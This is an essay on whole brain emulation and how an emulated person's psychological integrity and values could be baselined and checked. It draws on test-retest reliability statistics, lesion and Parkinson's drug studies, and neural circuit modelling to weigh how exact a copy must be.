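# Keeping an emulated human mind psychologically intact: fidelity, embodiment, speed, copying and isolation

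## What brain emulation is and what could go wrong in the mind

Whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software on a computer. No one has yet done this with a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the account that most later writers start from. In this account, technicians scan the brain in fine detail, and software turns the scan into a model of the brain's parts and the rules by which each responds to its neighbours. A computer then runs the model, together with a simulated body and perhaps simulated surroundings. If the model is faithful enough, it behaves essentially as the original brain would have.

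When a human brain is emulated, the resulting mind is an emulated person, and the biological human whose brain was scanned is the original. The two will probably never meet, because mapping a brain down to its individual connections destroys it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians chemically fix the dead tissue and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. Nobody could therefore settle a doubt about the emulated person by asking the original.

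Emulating a brain is a stricter requirement than simulating it. A brain with inputs I changes state according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a second system with its own rule F simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and a matching starting state. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f after translating between the two systems' states, so that the outputs match because the workings match. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that the memory is gone.

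Even a true emulation will not track the original moment by moment. A circuit of just three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start will grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Anyone judging an emulated person's state of mind has to ask whether the behaviour falls within the range expected of the original, because a choice the original would not have made that day is not proof that something is wrong.

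Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible achievements in a ladder:

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined, so that every scanned object has a counterpart in the model |
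| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with ordinary brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but nobody in particular |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Person emulation | Success in a social role such as a job; at the limit, friends cannot tell it from the original |
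| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original, about whose future the original has reason to care as his or her own |

They confine their analysis to levels 1 to 5, because the top three depend on unsettled questions about consciousness and identity. None of the levels includes psychological health. A model could be recognisably one particular woman, keep most of her memories, do her job well, and still live in constant dread. Later success criteria from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, come a little closer to covering psychological health, because they require a preserved sense of self as well as cognitive ability. The foundation's researchers admit that such criteria depend on one's philosophy of mind.

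### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Work on brain emulation has reached insects. Researchers published the wiring of a female fruit fly's whole brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses (the contacts between neurons), and that of a male's entire nervous system in September 2026, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of the female fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. By mid-October the company had published no peer-reviewed account of the connection, and its engineers had designed how nerve signals become leg movements without being able to measure this in a fly.

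Zanichelli and colleagues report that about one cubic millimetre of human cortex had been mapped at synaptic detail, and that people had fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 identified cells in it. In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, simulating about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed. But the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, so the model matches a human brain in neuron count but hardly at all in its particular connections.

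Forecasts differ widely even for the mouse. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), whose author also worked on the 2025 report, describes a possible path to the wiring map alone in about five years. The McGovern Institute at MIT cites researchers who expect the map to take another 10 to 15 years. The Asimov Press article says a human emulation is likely within the next few decades, though not the next few years.

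### Why the mind has to arrive intact

Some people want emulation because they hope it will make advanced AI safer. Zanichelli and colleagues list among the field's motives the hope that machines whose architecture mirrors the human brain would be easier to align with human values. The Asimov Press essayist took up the subject for a similar reason, but has since become less certain of it, given how fast AI is developing. A more direct plan would give emulated humans the important or dangerous work, including safety research, on the ground that they already have human values.

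All of these plans make the large assumption that the values survive the scan, the modelling and a long period of running. People who are psychotic, or who have gone weeks without proper sleep, do not reliably keep their judgement, and nobody would give them a safety-critical job because of the character they show when well. An emulated person might also be content but hold different values from the original. Such drift, a lasting change in personality or values, could matter more to everyone else than distress would, and it would be harder to notice because the person would not complain.

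The emulated person also has a stake. If level 6b is attainable, there would be someone who could suffer from a bad copy or a bad life.

### Does illness come with the copy?

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, a philosopher in Kraków and a psychiatrist in London, argue that a faithful emulation is bound to be capable of mental illness. Their argument has three premises:

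1. Everything the mind does is the work of the brain.
2. Human brains have a built-in propensity to develop mental disorders.
3. An emulation at level 5 or above must, by definition, do everything that the brain it copies can do.

It follows that the emulation has the same propensity. By disorder they mean a clinically significant disturbance in thinking, emotion or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction. They assume a healthy original, since a faithful copy of an ill brain would be ill simply because the original was. The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises.

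Premise 2 is the easiest to grant. Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite figures showing that 21% of American adults had a mental illness in 2020, that 5.6% had a serious one, and that about one person in four in England has some mental health problem each year. These figures show that the brain can go wrong, but we can't tell from them how often an emulated brain would, because they describe people who have human bodies and face illness, unemployment and bereavement. The person scanned would probably not be a random member of the public either, since whoever pays for the scan can choose whom to scan. An operator who controls the emulated person's whole environment might see a rate of mental illness much lower than 21%, or much higher.

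Premise 1 conflicts with the view that people think with their whole bodies. Krzanowski and Krzanowski acknowledge this objection and set it aside. Sandberg and Bostrom had already allowed for it by assuming that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body. If the objection is right, the conclusion no longer follows, because an emulated brain alone would lack some functions of the mind. The emulated person would still have problems, but they would arise because the emulation was built without part of what kept the original steady, rather than being inherited from the original.

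The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is weaker than it looks. To support it, Krzanowski and Krzanowski quote Sandberg and Bostrom's descriptions of a mind emulation and of level 6b, then apply them to everything from level 5 up. But level 5 requires only that the emulation resemble this brain more than any other and have *most* of its memories and skills. A machine could meet that standard and still lack some of the original's functions, such as the capacity for psychosis or whatever held psychosis off. A builder could not work out from a definition which of these was missing, because a definition does not establish that a given machine satisfies it. In another respect the premise is too cautious. Level 4 already includes the full range of behaviour typical of the species, and a condition that affects a fifth of adults in a year is surely typical, so an emulation may have the propensity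 for it before it resembles anyone in particular.

The more faithfully an emulation copies a brain, the less reason there is to expect it to be immune to mental illness. Krzanowski and Krzanowski's conclusion is also conditional, since it holds only if emulation is possible and Sandberg and Bostrom's assumptions are correct. Even so, this is awkward for builders, because an engineer who removed the capacity for depression would be changing the person, and might remove the capacity for grief too. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that, with enough data on a brain's parts, one can emulate it without understanding how the whole works. If that is true, people may one day be able to run a mind they don't know how to repair.

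Krzanowski and Krzanowski also remark that an emulation is an artefact, and that artefacts have flaws, some of which might show up as mental disorders. They distinguish these flaws from the brain's own propensity to mental disorder, which would remain even in an almost perfectly reliable machine, but do not pursue them. The flaws matter at least as much to anyone who has to run an emulated person. Zanichelli and colleagues note that current models still largely omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how whole populations of neurons respond. Many psychiatric drugs act on these systems, so leaving them out of an emulation might both cause an illness and prevent the usual drugs from treating it.

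The two sources of trouble call for different responses, so it helps to tell them apart. Trouble carried over from the original brain should often have a history, either in the original person's past or in their family. It would probably resemble a known psychiatric condition, and the treatments that helped the original are the natural place to start. Trouble introduced by the builders might appear in the first minutes of running, fit no diagnosis, and recur in people who have nothing in common except the emulation software. If five unrelated emulated people all report that faces look wrong, it is sensible to suspect the model of vision. These signs are imperfect, since a crude model may expose a weakness that the original person had kept in check for decades.

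### Operations with no human precedent

Even a flawless emulation of a healthy person would face things that no human being has gone through. The operator could apply a speedup, running the emulation faster than a living brain. At 1,000 times normal speed, one day outside would bring about 2.7 years of subjective time, which is time as the emulated person experiences it. The operator could also store a saved state, a complete record of the emulation at one moment, and start a second running person from it. This copy would have the same memories up to that moment and a separate life afterwards. In a rollback, the operator restarts a person from an earlier saved state, and everything since then is lost. An emulated person would have a virtual body, a simulated body that gives the brain its sensations and carries out its movements, only if somebody built one, and it might consist of only eyes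 and a voice.

These operations can also be combined. Someone could run a copy for a subjective year in a single morning, take the results, and restore the copy to its state before the work began. Economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the most detailed forecast of emulated life, describes firms that routinely do this sort of thing, with workers running at many speeds and copies that exist for a single day's task. Nobody has direct evidence on whether a human mind could stand it.

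### Using evidence from living people

The evidence has to come from biological humans, so we need to identify the mechanism behind each finding and ask whether an emulated person would share that mechanism before saying how much of the finding carries over.

Suppose a study finds that prisoners have far more depression than people outside. Some of the harm comes from violence, the fear of it, and poor food. An emulated person need not face these, because the operator does not have to simulate an assault or a bad diet. Some of the harm comes from losing friends and control over one's own day. A faithful emulation would react to these losses too, because it reproduces the brain they act on. The figure for prisoners therefore cannot be applied directly to emulated people. A study of volunteers who lived alone in safety and ate well would be a better guide to what isolation does to an emulated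 person, even if it found smaller effects and had fewer subjects.

Isolation could be worse for an emulated person than anything in the prison studies, even if emulation removes the hardships of biology. A prisoner in a bare cell still has a heartbeat, a meal that marks the middle of the day and a guard's footsteps in the corridor. An emulated person has these only if someone supplies them, so the human figures are not a worst case.

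Whether something that harms biological people also harms an emulated person depends largely on where the mechanism is. If it is in the brain, the emulated person shares it to the extent that the copy has fidelity, meaning that its workings match the original's. If it involves the gut, hormones or heart, it operates only if the virtual body includes those systems. Researchers often know that a condition harms people without knowing how. In those cases, until tests show otherwise, it is prudent to assume that the harm carries over and that whatever protects biological people from it does not. If these assumptions are wrong, the operator has wasted some computing time simulating company or a heartbeat that the person did not need.

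## Recording who the person is before the scan

An operator can test whether an emulated person is still psychologically intact only if somebody has recorded what the original was like. The recording has to happen before the scan, because afterwards there is no living brain to test. Whoever makes it also has to decide what to look for, since a mind can fail to be intact in at least four ways: the person may be in distress, have a mental disorder, have a different personality, or hold different values.

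Distress, mental disorder, personality change and a change in values can each occur without the others. A widower who wakes as an emulation and misses his wife is distressed, but his mind works as it should and his temperament and principles are unchanged. A woman who becomes calmly certain that a double has replaced her brother has a delusion, and therefore a disorder, even if it doesn't upset her and she is as warm and honest as before. A man who used to fill his house with guests may now prefer two friends and a book. If he is content, works well and cares about the same causes, only his personality has changed. A person who once refused to deceive anyone may now do so whenever it is convenient, while remaining cheerful, healthy and sociable.

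An operator who asked only whether people were happy would notice the widower but miss the deceiver. They also need different responses. The widower needs company, the deluded woman needs a psychiatrist, and the quieter man may need nothing. The deceiver should not be doing safety-critical work. The four changes will often occur together, since a long depression may well change how someone treats friends, but the baseline has to include measures that can detect each one alone.

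### What the baseline should contain

A baseline measurement is useful only if it gives roughly the same result when repeated. Psychologists measure this with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone's relative standing is exactly the same both times and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second.

**Cognitive tests.** *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes giving the original and the emulation the same large battery of tests and measuring fidelity by how closely the two profiles agree. Its examples include the N-back task, in which people watch a stream of letters and respond when a letter matches the one N places earlier, and the Stroop test, in which they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The emulation should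 match the original's weaknesses too, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic.

Some tests are more reliable than others, and Linssen and Koene give no retest figures for the ones they list, so the operator should measure reliability, ideally on the original. Blampied (2022) notes in *Reliable change and the reliable change index* that scores on tests of learning and thinking change with repetition even when ability does not. An emulated person who remembers taking a test might therefore do better than the original did, which could hide a real loss. It would help if the original took each test several times before the scan, until the score stopped rising.

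Someone could also match the original on all these tests and have none of the original's memories. Linssen and Koene therefore include questions about personal memories. The diary-trained language model could answer any that the diary covered, so the useful questions are about things nobody wrote down. For example, the person's sister could keep a few childhood memories to herself until after the scan, then ask about them.

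The rest of the baseline needs similar protection. If the builders adjust a model until it reproduces the original person's scores, those scores can no longer show whether the model is faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend checking brain models against neural recordings that the modellers did not use, and the same rule should apply to a personality profile. Someone outside the building team should keep part of the profile hidden from the builders.

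Most **personality questionnaires** measure the Big Five traits: emotional stability, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A meta-analysis, *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment*, combined 848 retest coefficients and found averages from .69 for agreeableness to .76 for extraversion. Careful testing over a short interval can give higher figures. For *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (2022), Henry, Thielmann and colleagues gave 416 people the same questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. It measures six broad traits, which overlap with the Big Five and add honesty-humility. The median reliability was .88 for the broad traits, .81 for the narrower traits within them, and .65 for single questions. The researchers chose two weeks because people would probably have forgotten their answers by then but would not yet have changed.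 An earlier study that they cite found only .74 to .80 for three of the broad traits over two years, presumably because some people had changed.

A questionnaire of this kind leaves out whatever people can't see in themselves or would rather not admit.

**Value surveys.** The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the standard questionnaires on what people hold important. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes the current one, in which people read 57 statements about an imaginary person, such as that caring for nature is important to her, and rate how similar they are to her. The ratings give scores for 19 values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people and could measure 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. This is internal reliability, which measures whether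 answers about the same value agree within one sitting. Retest reliability, which measures whether scores stay consistent between sittings, is poorer. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites averages of about .65 for an older Schwartz survey and .64 for his ten basic values. This is unfortunate because the person would probably not report a change in their values.

Value surveys record what people say matters to them, which may differ from what they would make sacrifices for. An emulated person who is afraid of being switched off has a reason to give the original's answers, and probably remembers them. Linssen and Koene note that tests can include checks for inconsistency and exaggeration, though these would not catch someone who lies consistently.

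**Clinical interviews.** A clinician asks about symptoms and history and decides whether the person has a disorder. The interview can detect delusions that personality questionnaires don't cover, but it depends on what the person is willing to reveal, and the clinician may have no name for a condition caused by a software flaw. Its reliability is the chance that a second interview leads to the same diagnosis, and a person near the borderline may gain or lose a diagnosis without changing much. Clinicians should therefore also record symptom severity as a number. According to Blampied, researchers usually assume that repeatedly filling in anxiety and depression scales doesn't affect the scores through practice.

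**Reports by people who know the person.** Friends may notice that someone has become colder before that person does. But they don't see private misery, and they may look for changes because they know about the scan. Their view also differs from the person's own even before the scan. Henry and colleagues report, from an earlier study of 2,863 pairs, a median correlation of only .54 between people's ratings of themselves and another person's ratings of them on the broad traits. For sincerity it was .20. If a friend and an emulated person disagree about the emulated person's sincerity, that is no sign of damage, because the friend and the original would probably have disagreed too. The operator would also have to ask each friend twice before the scan to find out retest reliability, which these correlations don't measure.

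The record could include money the person gave away, jobs they refused on principle, and promises they kept at a loss. These decisions are the best evidence of values because the person gave something up to make them. But the person made each decision only once, in circumstances that will not recur, so its retest reliability can't be measured in the usual way. A partial remedy is to present the original with realistic choices, some of them with real money, then present them again a few weeks later and count how many answers change. If the original changes two answers in ten, the same number of changes by the emulated person is no cause for concern.

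### How far a score has to move

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, gave therapists a way to tell whether a patient's score had changed by more than measurement error would explain. Psychologists call it the reliable change index:

RC = (later score − earlier score) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of scores in a comparison group, and r is the test-retest reliability. The typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − r), and the formula includes the 2 because both scores contain error. If nothing has really changed, the index will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

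In Jacobson and Truax's worked case, a patient goes from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale with an SD of 7.5 and a reliability of .80. Dividing the change by the standard error of the difference, 4.74, gives a reliable change index of 3.16, so the improvement is very probably real. But the patient may still be unwell, because 47.5 is closer to the unwell average of 40 than to the healthy average of 60. An operator has to compare the emulated person's score with those of healthy and unwell people to look for disorder, and with the original person's score, which may have been unusual all along, to look for drift.

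With an SD of 10 and a reliability of .80, the denominator is 6.3, so one person's score has to move about 12 points before the change exceeds measurement error. The same calculation for the questionnaires above gives these thresholds:

| Measure | Retest reliability | Change needed, in SDs | Where an average person would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad traits over 13 days (Henry and colleagues) | .88 | 0.96 | Above 83% of people |
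| Narrower traits (Henry and colleagues) | .81 | 1.21 | Above 89% |
| Big Five traits (meta-analysis) | .69 to .76 | 1.54 to 1.36 | Above 94% to 91% |
| Schwartz's ten basic values | .64 | 1.66 | Above 95% |

Someone's concern for other people's welfare could fall from average to the lowest tenth of the population, and one survey before the scan and one after would not establish that it had changed.

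McAleavey (2021) objects to the index for this reason in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, arguing that it is highly insensitive to real changes and is the best available method in only a few situations. On the scale with the 12-point threshold, a true fall of 8 points would go unnoticed about three times in four. That may be acceptable for a therapist who doesn't want to claim a cure too early, but it poorly suits an operator who needs to know whether a person who does dangerous work has changed. Lowering the threshold catches more real changes but adds to the false alarms, some of which will occur at any threshold. If an operator tests 25 narrow traits, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about one false alarm per round of testing even when the person hasn't changed.

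The result also depends on which r goes into the formula. Many researchers use internal consistency, which they can calculate from a single sitting, while McAleavey accepts only short-interval retest figures. In Henry and colleagues' study, the narrow trait of unconventionality had an internal consistency of .54 and a retest reliability of .78, so the change needed is 1.9 SDs using the first figure and 1.3 using the second. The retest figure is the right one here because the operator wants to compare two occasions. Blampied adds that a questionnaire's error varies with the group tested, and nobody has norms for emulated people. The best substitute is the original person's own variation, measured over many sessions.

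### Averaging over copies

An operator can reduce the error by testing many copies of the emulated person at once. To find out whether a year of unusual work has changed the person, the operator could start 100 copies from a state saved before that year and 100 from a state saved after it, give all 200 the questionnaire, and compare the two averages. Averaging 100 scores divides the error by 10, so the threshold for detecting a change falls from about 12 points to about 1.2.

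That figure assumes that the copies' errors are independent. If the software is deterministic, identical copies given identical input will answer identically, so testing 100 of them is no better than testing one. The operator would have to give each copy its own random neural noise, or at least ask each one the questions in a different order. Even then, the copies would share whatever mood the person was in when the operator saved the state. If the errors within each batch of 100 have a correlation of 0.1, the threshold is about 4 points, and no number of extra copies will bring it below 3.9. Using states saved on different days would help more.

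Copies help much less with the comparison to the original, who cannot be copied. If the original took the test once, the error in that score remains however many copies take it, so the threshold cannot fall below about 8.8 points. If the original took it on ten occasions with independent errors, testing 100 copies would lower the threshold to about 2.9 points. After the scan, a team cannot make up for having run too few baseline sessions.

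### Comparing copies under different conditions

The same method allows an experiment that is impossible with biological people. The operator saves an emulated person's state, starts two groups of copies from it, and changes a single condition for one group, such as giving its members virtual bodies without a heartbeat. After the same amount of subjective time, testers who don't know which group is which give both the same battery of tests.

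In an ordinary clinical trial, random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, but they still consist of different people. Blampied complains that the group average hides what the treatment did for a particular patient. Here every member of both groups is the same person up to the moment of copying, so any difference beyond noise comes from the heartbeat, and the result is about this person. The effects of practice on the tests and of any mood inherited from the saved state largely cancel out. The result might differ on another day, which is a reason to repeat the experiment from other saved states.

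Linssen and Koene suggest something similar for engineering choices. They would run variants of a model that differ in, for example, the timestep (the interval at which the software updates the brain's state) and compare the test results. They say such variants are easy to run, which is true as far as the computing goes.

If emulated people are conscious, each copy is a person. A trial of whether silence causes hallucinations can detect the effect only if some copies hallucinate, and someone then has to decide what happens to them. Operators could limit the harm by changing conditions slightly, keeping trials short and stopping at the first clear difference. Refusing to run any trials also carries a risk, because the next person emulated would live for subjective years in untested conditions. Operators should ask the original about such experiments before the scan, although it is doubtful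 that anyone can consent on behalf of a copy who will experience the result.

Comparing copies also can't reveal flaws in the brain model, because all the copies run on the same model and a flaw affects both groups equally. If the model makes everyone slightly less afraid of death, only a comparison with the baseline can show it. Linssen and Koene expect personality, desires and goals to shift simply because a person has left their biological body, so they suggest giving the first battery of tests immediately after the upload, before the person has time to adapt. Even then, a difference could come from the shock of waking up rather than from the scan or the model.

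The baseline describes the original at the time of the scan, but biological people change as they age. If someone scanned at 40 is less ambitious after ten subjective years, the original might have lost just as much ambition by 50. Testing biological people of the same age and background over ten years would show the range of normal change, but nobody can find out where in that range the original would have been.

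## How exact the copy has to be

No scan or model will be perfect, so every emulated person will differ from the original in some way, and an operator who required an exact match could never run anyone. But a copy that seems normal in conversation might have the original's memories and lack the original's self-control, so the operator needs to know which errors change the person. Doctors have recorded what happened to some of the many people whose brains were altered by tumours, operations or drugs.

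### Disturbances that changed people

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had started using child pornography and had made sexual advances to his stepdaughter. The behaviour faded after surgeons removed an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe, according to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*. It returned when the tumour grew back and stopped again after a second operation. The behaviour changed with the tumour four times, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

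Burns acknowledged that the tumour might have released urges the man already had. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) reviews 64 published cases of people who sexually abused or pursued children after brain damage or disease. Doctors had documented the earlier sexual interests of 26 of them, 21 of whom had shown no interest in children beforehand. Most of the 64 had also committed other impulsive acts, many of them not sexual, so Joyal concludes that the damage usually weakened general self-control rather than creating a new desire. These patients still seem able to tell right from wrong. An emulated person with the same fault might give the same answers as the original on a value survey and then act against them.

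Ordinary ability tests can miss this kind of damage too. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, who had lost the underside and lower inner surface of both frontal lobes in an operation. He scored in the superior range on intelligence tests and his other neurological examinations were normal, but he could no longer meet his personal or professional responsibilities, and doctors thought he was faking illness. Eight years later he had not improved. Patients with damage higher up or on the outer surface of the frontal lobes did not change in this way.

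Neither man's injury was small. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease are a closer match for the faults of a nearly perfect emulation, because they change a chemical signal across much of the brain without cutting a single connection. The disease kills cells that make dopamine, and drugs called dopamine agonists imitate it. Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, looked for four disorders of self-control in 3,090 patients in a study known as DOMINION. Staff chose patients at random from those attending specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, and the raters did not know who was taking what. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives the results:

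| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

DOMINION alone can't show that the drugs caused the difference. The researchers saw each patient only once, and the patients' own doctors had decided who took an agonist, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Boehringer Ingelheim, which sells one of the agonists, paid for the study, although it would have benefited commercially from a smaller difference.

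A later French study followed 411 patients over time and makes a causal link more likely. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* reports that about 45% developed such a disorder within five years. The risk rose with dose and length of treatment, and the problems gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drug. The 45% figure is probably less exact than DOMINION's because the researchers relied on one item of a general rating scale.

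Some people are more vulnerable than others. DOMINION patients who reported a family history of gambling problems had 2.21 times the odds of an impulse control disorder, according to MDedge. In the Spanish study described in *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, 12.7% of 613 patients had such a disorder, compared with about three (1.6%) of 179 healthy people. The affected patients were more likely to have been impulsive before the illness.

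The same error in the dopamine settings might therefore ruin one emulated person and leave five others unharmed, so five people doing well on the software doesn't show that it is safe for a sixth. The size of the risk in these patients can't be applied to emulated people, because the patients' dopamine systems were already failing and nobody knows what error in a model would correspond to a given dose.

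### Which parts of the brain need the most care

Damage to character doesn't always come from one place in the brain, so builders can't protect it by taking special care over that place alone. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2017), Darby, Horn and colleagues searched the medical literature for people who turned to crime after a brain lesion (an area of damage) and found 17 cases in which the timing was clear. Fifteen people had no record of crime before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes.

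Nine of the 17 lesions were in the inner or lower frontal lobes, three in or near the amygdala, three at the front of the temporal lobes, and two elsewhere. To see what the sites had in common, Darby and colleagues searched brain scans of healthy people at rest for regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at each site. All 17 sites were connected in this way to the underside of the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. Sixty-three lesions that had caused other symptoms did not share this pattern.

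The common network overlapped with regions that are active when people judge what things are worth or work out what others are thinking, but not with regions for empathy or for deliberate control of attention and action. Darby and colleagues then found nearly the same network in 23 further cases, though 20 of these were people already in prison whose lesions doctors had found by chance.

In an emulation, a fault in one region can cause trouble in the regions connected to it. Long-range wiring may matter as much as the regions themselves. *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior highlight importance of white matter* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people who began committing crimes after a brain lesion more often had damage to the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between the frontal and temporal lobes. If a tracing program lost such a bundle, the emulation would have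 a serious fault even with every neuron in place.

But the network may be less uniform than it first appeared. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 lesions using brain activity during tasks, and found that their maps overlapped by 29.4% at most. It would be reasonable to check the frontal and temporal regions first, but unwise to copy the others less exactly.

### Disturbances that left people much the same

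All of this evidence comes from people who changed. Darby and colleagues started from offenders and looked for lesions, so their work shows where offenders' lesions tend to be, but not how often people with such lesions offend. Michael Fox, the study's senior researcher, told the Harvard Gazette (*Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior*, 2017) that the approach's predictive value was still unknown.

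The published cases are also a skewed sample, because doctors tend to write up a single patient only when the lesion and the crime coincide, as the forensic psychiatrist Seena Fazel pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*. In his own review of 35 studies and 1,288 people, the most common finding was no difference in grey matter volume between violent people and others. The psychologist Graeme Fairchild raised the possibility that the behaviour leads to the brain injuries, since people who fight and drive drunk injure their heads more often.

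Only a small fraction of people with damage at any given site become criminals. Huw Williams, a neuropsychologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, puts the risk of crime after brain injury at about twice the usual rate, which still leaves most injured people law-abiding. The link is loose even among people who became aggressive after an injury. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* placed the lesions of 47 such patients in a group centred on the lower inner frontal lobes, and 22 of those patients had no reported crime.

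The crime figures, however, understate how often an injury changes someone's character, because a person can become cold, reckless or unreliable without breaking any law. The medical literature on EVR, for example, concerns failed responsibilities rather than offences.

Deep brain stimulation is another test of robustness. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, usually to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and the electrodes deliver pulses for years. Philosophers have often written that this changes patients' personalities. Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that such claims were multiplying while very few researchers had collected data to support them. The thin evidence for frequent personality change doesn't show that such change is rare, but it does suggest that a steady disturbance at a single site need not change who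 a person is.

In DOMINION, 83% of the Parkinson's patients on agonists had none of the four disorders when the researchers assessed them, which also suggests that a brain can often tolerate a lasting chemical change.

### Circuits that match until something strains them

Brains may tolerate errors because many different settings can produce the same behaviour. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modelled a circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters, in which groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. They ran more than 20 million versions of their three-cell model, each with a different combination of cell properties and connection strengths. Versions with widely different settings produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

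A model of a brain may therefore work without every setting being right. But a correct rhythm is weak evidence that the settings are correct. Suppose a neuron's excitation and inhibition are both 30% too strong in the model. While the person is calm, the errors cancel and the neuron fires at the right rate. If fear then raises excitation alone, the errors no longer cancel and the rate is wrong.

Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues later warmed the stomach circuits of crabs in a dish. The neurons kept their firing order from about 7 °C to 23 °C, though the rhythm sped up. At more extreme temperatures the circuits failed in different ways in different animals, although their rhythms had looked alike when cool. The failures were reversible.

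The crabs' circuits had at least developed in animals that had to survive changes in sea temperature. Settings that a modeller chose because they fitted some recordings have had no such test, and they might fail well inside the range of conditions that a living brain can handle. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of a brain's ordinary activity often cannot determine a model's settings. They recommend perturbation experiments, in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off and record what the rest of the network does.

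Nobody could do that neuron by neuron to a human original, but milder perturbations are possible. Before the scan, the original could take some of the baseline tests after a missed night of sleep, after a few drinks, under time pressure, and while recovering from a general anaesthetic that they needed anyway. If a missed night of sleep makes the original 15% slower and slightly irritable but makes the emulated person paranoid, the model is wrong even if the two were identical when rested, and a baseline recorded only on good days would not reveal the error.

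### Random errors and shared errors

The size of an error in one part of the copy is a poor predictor of the harm it does. The harm also depends on whether errors in different parts are independent.

If a neuron has 10,000 inputs of similar strength and the model gets each one wrong by about 10%, too high or too low at random, the errors mostly cancel. The typical percentage error in the total shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so in this case it is 10% / √10,000, or 0.1%.

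Now suppose that the model has a neuromodulator setting 2% too high, and that this setting scales all 10,000 inputs. Every input is 2% too strong, nothing cancels, and the total is 2% too strong as well. With both kinds of error present, the typical error is

√(s² + r²/N)

where s is the shared error, r is the independent error in each input, and N is the number of inputs. With s at 2% and r at 10%, the result is 2.002%. Rescanning the brain to remove every one of the random errors would reduce it to 2%. A builder with a limited budget should correct the neuromodulator setting first.

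The errors cancel less well when a few inputs dominate. If 100 strong inputs supply half of the total and 9,900 weak ones supply the rest, the same 10% errors produce a typical error of about 0.5%, five times as large as before.

Small shared errors can also have large effects, because many neurons fire according to a small difference between strong excitation and strong inhibition. If excitation totals 100 units and inhibition 90, the net drive is 10. A model that makes all inhibition 2% too strong adds 1.8 units of inhibition, which cuts the net drive by 18%. Independent errors of 10% in each of 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory inputs would change the net drive by only about 2.3%. Living circuits counteract some imbalances, but a model would do so only if its builders had modelled that adjustment correctly.

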